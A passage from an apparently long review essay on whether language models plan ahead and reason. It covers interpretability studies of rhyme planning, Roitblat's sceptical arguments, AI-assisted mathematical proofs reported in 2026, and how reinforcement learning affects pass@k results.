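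When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". So the representation met both conditions. Suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the newline.

The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" to the model's activations on 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word 70 per cent of the time. Some of the new lines led up to the word well. After a line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" in place of a line ending in "night". Other lines did not, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70 per cent figure therefore measures forward planning, but is a weaker measure of how often the model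 prepared a suitable context.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They also report that their tracing satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as existence proofs, so the couplet shows that a language model can plan a line, but not how common such planning is.

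### Models that sometimes plan and sometimes improvise

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a procedure for distinguishing planning from improvisation. They look for features that point to a word the model will write later, weaken them at an earlier token, and let the model rewrite the text from there. They count the model as planning if the later word disappears and both the next token and some of the text in between change. They count it as improvising if weakening the features has an effect only immediately before the later word.

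They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no features passed the test for planning. Features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to", "must") seem to have combined at the last word to select "habit". This small model thus improvised an acceptable couplet, whereas Claude had planned ahead.

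The same model sometimes planned when writing computer programs. Out of 60 short tasks that it could solve, the procedure identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the rest. One task was to sort a list of records by their second item. The program had to contain the number 1, because the programming language counts items from 0. Features for "1" were already active when the model was about to write the comma that comes before the sorting instruction. When the researchers weakened these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

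Hanna and Ameisen tested whether larger models plan more. They used instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and first tested them on sentences like the one about the accountant. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Weakening the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely, even in the middle-sized models. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", perhaps because the model writes "a" by default and needs a plan only to write "an".

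Inability to work out the answer does not fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar test, they had to say how many animals remained after some had left. They could calculate the number but did not use it in time to choose "is", and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

Planning a whole line of verse was much harder for the models. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed its second line about 60 per cent of the time. The larger models did little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line break caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

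The researchers then steered the models towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to it about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last words from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the wording of the steered lines had not made that rhyme noticeably easier to produce.

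Researchers found hints of planning over a few words. Some features for "night" seemed to prepare the phrase "in the night". But when the researchers strengthened such features while models continued ordinary stories, at most 10 per cent of the continuations made sense, contained the intended word and had wording adapted to fit it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after it has run out of easier ways to lower its loss. Teacher forcing may further reduce the pressure to learn planning, as in the path-star task, because the training program supplies the word "an" even if the model failed to predict it. Some planning still emerged in this case.

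### Finding the rhyme and changing it

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base and instruction-tuned versions. To steer each model towards a rhyme, they took its average activations for first lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed too.

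Maar and colleagues also measured whether the earlier words of the second line led towards its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. The model no longer had a rhyme to match, but every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. When a line had been steered towards a particular rhyme, the new word also tended to have that rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion weights.

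They found similar effects in question answering. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. They also asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left after 4 of 7 were lost. Steering it towards the wrong answer, 1, made it write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1". Steering had therefore changed more than the grammar, and the representation of the number seems to have influenced the verb.

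In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where a model holds information about a coming rhyme and whether it uses the information there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion weights, but did not say whether these were base models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme far better than a probe at the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, a probe predicted the eighth token ahead no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. This fits the finding in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) that how far ahead models plan depends on the task.

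Ma and Rui tested whether the newline mattered by running each model on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one run into the other, either at that last word or at the newline, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table shows the percentage of switches when they replaced the activations in every layer. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

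| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the information at the newline. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moved from the last word to the newline about halfway through the network's 62 layers. Five attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens, accounted for most of the transfer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are imprecise, but that imprecision is too small to explain the gap between 67% and 2%.

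### Why the studies seem to disagree

The results conflict less than the conclusions. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the last word worked in all their models, whereas steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a plan. Steering at the last word may make the model process "wing" as if it were "light". That would change the rhyme even in a model that selects no ending in advance and refers back to the previous line only when it needs the rhyme.

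On the two-condition definition, this could still be planning if the record of the earlier word influences both the ending and the words leading up to it. But Claude's "rabbit" features represented a particular word that had not yet appeared, rather than only the sound the line had to match. Maar and colleagues had limited success producing this kind of control in open models. When they tried to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, steering changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

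The two tests of backward planning also differ in how much preparation a line needs to pass. Maar and colleagues checked whether a line led to its rhyme more often than chance, and a line might pass because of the last two or three words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards a new rhyme and checked whether the steered line prepared for it better than the original line did. A small amount of preparation could pass the first test and barely affect the result of the second. Hanna and Ameisen also used a rule that finds only some of the relevant features, so their steering may have left part of the original rhyme in place.

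Together, the studies suggest that models commonly keep track of a required sound, some prepare a short phrase to reach it, and few of those tested choose a particular word a whole line ahead. Planning increases with size within a family, but size alone can't explain the differences between families, since Gemma 3 27B uses the newline and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B does not. Ma and Rui leave open whether the network's design or its training causes these differences.

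### What base models can do

Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku can't isolate the effect of prediction training, but results from several of the open models can. Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in all the base models they tested. The strong effect at the newline also appeared in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so it did not originate in instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned versions generally rhymed better and scored higher on measures of planning.

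Nainani and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on the 24 programming tasks they could classify. The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the instruction-tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it had planned. The researchers had selected tasks that the instruction-tuned model could solve, so the base model could not have outscored it. That selection doesn't explain why all six of the base model's failures were on planning tasks, which would happen by chance about once in 78 times.

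The base model did plan on some of the tasks it failed. In one, it had to write a formula for the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. It had features for the "2" that the correct formula needed, but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refined the model's planning and did not create it.

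Hanna and Ameisen found that base versions of Qwen3 were slightly better than instruction-tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but much worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a sum. They attribute this to the training text, since the first task resembles ordinary prose and instruction tuning concentrates more on mathematics. So prediction training can produce latent planning, at least over short distances, contrary to the sceptics' claim that it never does.

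### From rhymes to several goals

Writing a couplet involves more than one aim. According to Anthropic's summary of the Claude research for general readers, the second line has to rhyme and make sense. The "rabbit" features helped the model meet both constraints. But "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", and both can end a sensible line, so choosing between them doesn't require giving up one aim for the other. By contrast, a family choosing between a care home and a live-in carer may have no option that satisfies everyone.

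Adding "green" to the poems created a conflict in which the model often kept the sense and lost the rhyme, but only because the researchers had forced the ending on it. The experiment therefore can't show how the model would weigh sense against rhyme without intervention. The wrong minus sign in Gemma's formula is a closer parallel, because the two possible plans were competing without any intervention. But one of those plans was a mistake, whereas the mother's safety and her independence are both good reasons.

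The rhyme results make one part of multi-goal reasoning more plausible, since they show that a model can represent more than one possible ending and that one of these can influence the words before it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* also reports that models retain information about correct continuations that they don't produce. Similarly, a model might represent both a care home and a live-in carer before recommending either, and choose its opening sentences accordingly. This could be useful, or the opening sentences could merely justify a choice the model has already made.

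A model that plans rhymes may not also plan advice. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B used different attention heads for rhymes and for answers to questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with the tasks that matter most for lowering the loss. Choices such as "an" before "accountant" come up constantly in ordinary text, and a wrong choice immediately raises the loss. Weighing a mother's garden against her risk of falling is rarer, and a model can often predict the next word of such a discussion without resolving the question.

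The same methods could test this more directly, though none of these studies did so. Researchers could look for separate representations of the mother's safety and her independence, weaken one, and see whether the model's recommendation shifted towards the other. They could then vary how often she falls and see whether more frequent falls gave safety more influence. A model that passed both tests would be doing something much closer to weighing goals than a model that chooses between "rabbit" and "habit".

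## Whether people supply the structure of the problems that models solve

Even a model that weighed safety against independence in its internal calculations might only be weighing aims that somebody had given it. Roitblat thinks this is usually the case. He argues that people do the difficult part of every problem that a language model seems to solve, and the model completes the rest. He makes four claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

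- People choose the data, the network, the training task, the problem, the criterion of success and the prompt. This is the "anthropogenic debt".
- Models turn every problem into one about patterns in language, and they fail if no suitable patterns exist.
- Adjusting parameters can't solve insight problems such as the mutilated checkerboard.
- A correct answer does not reveal how the model reached it.

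### Two examples of borrowed structure

In 1970 the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 visual puzzles. Each shows two sets of six line drawings, and the solver has to name a feature that every drawing in the first set has and every drawing in the second set lacks. The feature might be a shape, a position or a relation between shapes, and the solver gets no list of candidates.

Roitblat describes how a developer named Kharagorgiev tried to solve these puzzles with a neural network in 2018. Kharagorgiev first trained the network on a million images built from 24 basic elements, such as circles and quadrangles. He then gave it five images from each set and had it pick which of two further images belonged with the left-hand set. The network no longer had to output a description of the feature that distinguished the sets, and it could get half the answers right by guessing. Roitblat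 says that most of the system's intelligence came from Kharagorgiev.

That seems a fair description of this system. But the example shows only one way of simplifying a problem, and a developer can avoid the criticism by leaving the original question unchanged. Whether people have supplied the structure has to be checked case by case.

Roitblat's other main example is a 2024 study of medical diagnosis by Ethan Goh and colleagues, which compared doctors who could use a language model, doctors who couldn't, and the model working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors, who were not skilled at writing prompts, wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study really compared good prompts with poor ones, and that the people who wrote the good prompt supplied the difference in intelligence.

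The prompts are a serious confound, but they may not explain the whole difference, because doctors who used the model might also have ignored its correct suggestions. Running the model alone on the doctors' prompts would help to separate the two explanations. The refined prompt was also "zero-shot" (it contained no worked examples), so the model still had to work out the disease from the symptoms. Roitblat could have made more of the written cases, because somebody had already examined a patient and decided which findings to record before anyone typed a prompt.

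### Setting up once and solving many times

Roitblat credits the machine only with adjusting parameters by gradient descent, which happens during training. His list leaves out the reasoning that a trained model writes when someone asks it a question, which may run to thousands of tokens and normally doesn't change the model's weights. A similar list for a doctor would include her schools, textbooks and teachers, and credit her with some changes to the connections between her brain cells, but leave out her examination of patients.

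Roitblat also cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who divides machine learning into representation, evaluation and optimisation. Roitblat says that people provide the first two. Developers do decide how to turn words into tokens and numbers, but the features for "rabbit" and for rhyming sounds that researchers found inside Claude came from training, and nobody at Anthropic designed them.

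Simon and Newell's old reply, that a person would otherwise have a problem only with the first of several similar tasks, applies to most of the other items on Roitblat's list. Developers choose the number of layers and the optimisation method once, and the same model then answers questions about wills, rashes and Portuguese verbs. Only the problem and the prompt change each time, so the developers' choices can't explain why the model gets one question right and the next one wrong.

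People also have to do less for each new kind of problem than they used to. Simon lists what the General Problem Solver needed before it could start:

- a description of the solution, or a test for it
- terms for describing the starting point, the goal and the states in between
- operations for changing one state into another, with the conditions for using each
- a set of possible differences between states, with tests for detecting them
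- a table showing which operations reduce which differences

A language model usually gets a problem as a paragraph of English, which may still contain most of the problem's structure. For example, the long prompt about the ageing parent lists four aims and ranks them.

Roitblat's best example of how difficult it can be to set up a problem is Einstein's equation E = mc². Anyone who knows school algebra can use it to calculate an energy, but Einstein had to see that mass and energy, which physicists had treated as separate, were equivalent. Simon and Newell's reply doesn't answer this example, because nobody had to make that discovery a second time. Their reply shows that setting up a problem isn't always the hard part, but it could still be the hard part sometimes.

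People also rely on structure that others supplied. When a doctor works out that an old woman's tablets are making her fall, she uses the idea of a side effect, which she learned from others. Other people also wrote the doctor's textbooks and chose and marked her exercises. Roitblat takes his standard of general intelligence from a speech in which Simon and Newell predicted machines that could handle the whole range of problems "to which the human mind has been applied". No single person can handle that whole range, and a person can be intelligent without doing so.

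The comparison is inexact because humanity as a whole developed its own culture, whereas models received theirs from people. A doctor can also decide that the family has asked the wrong question. It therefore seems fairest to set aside what the doctor and the model learned earlier and consider only what other people contribute while the doctor or model works on the problem. Roitblat points out that ordinary people deal with small ill-structured problems every day. If a user has already picked out the relevant facts and options for a model, its answer is weak evidence that it could have picked them out itself.

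### Problems recast as text

Roitblat thinks language models only paraphrase their training text, and *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in *Strategy Science*, suggests a mechanism that would keep them close to it. Models assign high probabilities to patterns that are common in their training text. The program that draws each token then usually discards the least likely candidates. The article concludes that this filters out the rare formulations from which new ideas often come, and that current models cannot make scientific breakthroughs.

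The conclusion doesn't follow, because an unusual argument can consist of quite ordinary steps. Suppose a model reaches 20 points in a piece of reasoning where two continuations are equally reasonable, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It never writes anything surprising at any single point, but it could produce

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

different arguments, most of which nobody has written. Discarding rare tokens would not remove any of them. An idea that is improbable at the start can also become probable after a page of reasoning that leads up to it.

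This calculation doesn't show that any of the million arguments is good. *Mean Articulation Machines* grants that models can recombine familiar ideas, which it calls combinatorial creativity after the philosopher Margaret Boden, but denies that they can achieve transformational creativity. It says that their best mathematical results up to 2025 seemed to come from recombining patterns and taking a vote among several answers. McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiments likewise found that models tend towards probable text. This tendency doesn't set a fixed limit on how far a model can get from familiar text, which is an empirical question.

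### From success to method

The argument "if a model reasons, it will pass this test; it passed; therefore it reasons" is invalid, an error called affirming the consequent. Roitblat compares it to finding an empty cookie jar and concluding from that alone who took the cookies.

Roitblat illustrates the point with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle gives examples of one coloured grid changing into another, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. He imagines developers generating every grid pattern that fits the test's constraints and paying people to label the rule in each. A system that looked up these labels could pass, although people had done all the reasoning. The constraints would have to be very tight, since a grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours can be filled in 10^900 ways. But the scenario only has to be possible, because Roitblat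 is arguing that a high score does not prove reasoning.

Evidence can support a conclusion without proving it, though, and its strength depends on how well the rival explanations predict it. Let R be the hypothesis that a model reasons and M the hypothesis that it repeats stored answers, and suppose that someone considers them equally likely. After a success S, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid R) + P(S \mid M)}.$$

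If the test and its answers are on the internet, a reasoning model and a model with stored answers might each pass with probability 0.9, so a pass leaves the probability of R at 0.5. If the problem is hard and has no known answer, the reasoning model might solve it with probability 0.1 and the model with stored answers with probability 0.001, so a success raises the probability of R to 0.99. These numbers are invented, but they show why Roitblat's objection is strong against results on published benchmarks and much weaker against solutions to unsolved problems.

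Even if a model solves an unsolved problem, its success doesn't show whether it invented a technique or borrowed one from another field. Researchers can learn more by reading the solution, checking whether the idea works elsewhere, or intervening in the model's activations, as they did with the couplet about the carrot.

### Whether judging relevance can be computation

Roitblat thinks general intelligence may be possible but needs inventions that nobody has made yet. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the stronger claim that no algorithm could fully do what a living thing does when it makes sense of its surroundings.

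Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm needs symbols that are already defined and a result that somebody has specified. The world doesn't provide these ready-made. An animal looking for food, or a family worried about a fall, faces an unlimited number of facts and must decide which ones matter before it can apply any rule. They call this process relevance realisation, and describe it as turning ill-defined problems into well-defined ones.

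The difficulty can be seen as a regress, because a rule for picking out relevant facts would need another rule to select the facts it applies to, and so on. Jaeger and colleagues hold that organisms don't need such a rule because they are alive. An organism continually builds and repairs itself, so some things are good or bad for it. It also anticipates events and adapts to them. They argue that relevance comes from this way of existing, which no formal system can completely capture, and that cognition is therefore not fundamentally computation.

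But the regress is a problem only for a system that decides what is relevant by consulting an explicit rule. Suppose someone tells a language model that her mother has started falling. Without checking a list of relevant topics, the model might give a question about new medication a higher probability than one about the colour of the front door. Training on many accounts of falls has shaped its weights, much as experience shapes a doctor's judgement. A computer carries out every step, so at least some selection of relevant facts is computation, even if nobody can define relevance.

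Jaeger and colleagues could respond that the model gets its sense of relevance from people, who care about falls. This is true and a good reason to doubt that the model cares about the mother, but the family can use the question about tablets either way. The objection would matter more in practice if models failed whenever the relevant connection was missing from their training text.

### Insight problems with no known answer

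Roitblat wrote in 2025 that language models can report solutions to famous insight problems because people have published those solutions, but "would not" be able to solve insight problems that have no known answer.

Roitblat had described several such problems in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an article adapted from an earlier book. In one, a drawer contains five black socks for every four brown ones, and the solver must say how many to take out to be certain of a matching pair. Many people start calculating with the ratio. The answer is three, because three socks in two colours always include a pair. In another, two strings hang from a ceiling too far apart to reach both at once. The solver can tie a screwdriver to one string and set it swinging. Roitblat says the main difficulty in problems like these is abandoning the usual representation and finding a more productive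 one.

Roitblat makes this prediction because gradient descent improves a system by small steps, and each step needs a measure of progress. An insight problem has no such measure, because every attempt fails until the solver finds the right representation. He borrows a comparison from Kaplan and Simon, in which the solver is looking for a diamond in a dark room and can either keep feeling along the floor or look for the light switch. He says that a model can do either, but can't change from one to the other unless its designers built in both.

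This reasoning confuses the process that trains a model with what the trained model does. Small adjustments to the weights might produce a system that writes "try a different approach" when it is stuck and then does so, but whether they do needs to be tested.

Unsolved mathematical problems can test whether people supply the structure of the problems that models solve. In the article, Roitblat says that the solver of an insight problem receives no starting state, goal or set of tools. That definition would exclude mathematical conjectures, because they state a goal. But the sock problem and his favourite example, the mutilated checkerboard, state goals too. Judging by his examples, an insight problem can have a clear goal as long as the obvious way of looking at it doesn't work.

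### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems, and soon withdrew three of them. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly using a single prompt that told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and proved special cases of another 27 per cent.

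One of these problems concerned equations with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof settles the question without such a formula. Replacing the standard approach with one that works is very close to what Roitblat means by insight.

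Other solutions used a known idea where nobody had thought to use it. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat close up, like the surface of a ball) with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, Sauer wrote that this trick appeared in "deeply creative" solutions to two of the problems, which are very different from each other.

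Roitblat could object that a person invented the trick. He says a model given every paper on tiling could probably select the colouring argument for the checkerboard, and he wouldn't count that as general intelligence. But he also suggests that a theory of insight might involve analogy, and using an idea from one field in a distant one is a good example. And Sauer describes mathematicians as applying a few tricks again and again.

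Brute force is another possible explanation for the AI results. Roitblat contrasts trying every arrangement of dominoes, which settles only one board, with the colouring argument, which also works for others. Like the colouring argument, at least some of the AI results extend to other problems. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that within a week human researchers had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

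Only 21 per cent of the October results were counterexamples, the kind of result that a blind search could most easily find. The average solution took about three hours of computing on the scale of OpenAI's public models, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. If one serious attempt takes 20,000 tokens, that is enough for between 50 and 1,000 attempts. That is far too few to find a long proof without guidance, though it may be more than a person would have the patience to make.

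The October release was one of several successes. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Additions and multiplications are enough to calculate the determinant in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent. According to Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs show that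 the number of steps for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power, though more slowly than exponentially.

*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) describes how researchers and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the work on a problem about spanning trees, which connect every point in a network without forming loops. Claude found the first version of the algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard to solve even approximately. The researchers then simplified how the algorithm divides the network, replaced one of its subroutines and connected the hardness result to earlier work.

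These results refute Roitblat's prediction, because models have solved problems that had no known answer and needed a new way of looking at them. They also refute the claim in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models can't make scientific breakthroughs because of how they work. They weaken the claim about anthropogenic debt, at least where it concerns representation, because one general prompt can't have contained a separate idea for each of several hundred problems.

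They also count against the relevance realisation argument if it is read as a claim about what models can do in practice. For each problem, the model had to choose a few useful ideas from the whole of mathematics, and no text recorded which ones were useful. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company, said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude chose for Valiant's conjecture. Jaeger and colleagues could still be right about life and agency, but they would need to explain why this kind of selection doesn't count as relevance realisation.

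### What people still supplied

In October, the model solved about 6 per cent of the 4,000 problems completely. OpenAI has not published which ones it failed on, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Roitblat predicted that models couldn't solve such problems at all, so even a low success rate contradicts his prediction, but it also means that nobody can rely on a model to have the necessary insight. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so the solutions can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone.

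People chose the problems that the models solved. In 2009, for example, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about when quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. They cared about it because they had shown that, if true, it would rule out a large quantum advantage on most inputs for a broad class of yes-or-no questions. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI system proved it in November 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in October that it was not yet possible to show that AI was better than people at making conjectures.

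Sometimes people also supplied the direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years. Alpöge says in a letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he had planned to combine two very different ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to a comparable situation. Claude then "far outpaced" him and found many of the decisive steps. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do with an expert than alone.

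Most importantly, mathematics has a definite test of success. Anyone who accepts a proof's starting assumptions can check each step, and programs such as Lean can do so automatically. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from Understanding AI, reports that independent mathematicians ran several such programs on the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. It also raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

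Simon argued that finding a proof in logic isn't a fully well-structured problem, even with a fixed test for the proof, because nobody can list in advance all the ideas that might help. The same is true of these problems in mathematics, and models have now repeatedly found such ideas. A family deciding where an ageing parent should live can't list all the options in advance either, but they also have no fixed test for a good choice, so success in mathematics is evidence about only part of their problem.

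Even in mathematics, a test is useful only to the extent that it checks the right statement. In late November, a student in France launched a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems and Lean checks the results. According to the Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, some agents produced valid proofs of questions that somebody had formulated incorrectly. Lean accepted these proofs, but only someone who knew what the original question meant could tell that they answered a different one.

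## What reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning

Reasoning models like those that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 are trained with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning only selects among things the model could already do. If so, the model learned those abilities from next-token prediction, which is a problem for the sceptics' case. Researchers have tested whether the base model already has these abilities, mainly in mathematics and programming. Some compare models before and after reinforcement learning, and others try to get the same improvement from the base model without further training.

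### One step of training

In RLVR, the model answers a problem several times, and the training program strengthens the answers that score above the group's average and weakens the rest. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each answer's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage", where the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

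$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update raises the probability of the answer's tokens, or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, while a problem the model never solves has no effect. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in unnecessary steps. The method relies on averages over thousands of problems, where a useful step such as checking a sum should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

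### Counting several attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 0.01 probability of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 0.01, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92. Whether the model appears able to solve the problem therefore depends on which measure is used.

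Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of sets of k answers that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct and k is 2, three of the six pairs exclude it, so the estimate is 0.5.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. In this invented example, it makes problem A easy and problem B impossible.

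| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Pass@256 measures whether at least one of a model's 256 answers to a problem is correct, but someone still has to pick out a correct one.

### How base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reversal in real models with 7 to 32 billion weights, tested on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models generally caught up and then overtook them.

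In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on competition problems and tested on 821 others from the same collection. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement at one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. Five other training algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's.

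The trained models also seemed to solve few problems that the base models could not. On the 2024 edition of AIME, the American school competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues then found that, on two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, though two problems are limited evidence for the claim about probabilities.

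The base model may guide the search too strongly during reinforcement learning. There are far too many possible texts to explore at random, so a model learning from its own attempts stays close to what it would have written anyway. Most departures from that are nonsense and earn no reward.

Distillation trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at both small and large k. Distillation uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, so in this comparison prediction extended the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, which therefore helped shape the text the Qwen model learned to predict.

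### Whether the base models were lucky

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting it right at least once, so a high pass@1024 need not reflect much reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a model answers a problem correctly in 1 per cent of attempts, but only a tenth of those answers come with a correct chain of thought, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 92 per cent when only the answer counts and 23 per cent under CoT-pass@k.

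One study compared a base model with 32 billion weights to a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes a lot of physics.

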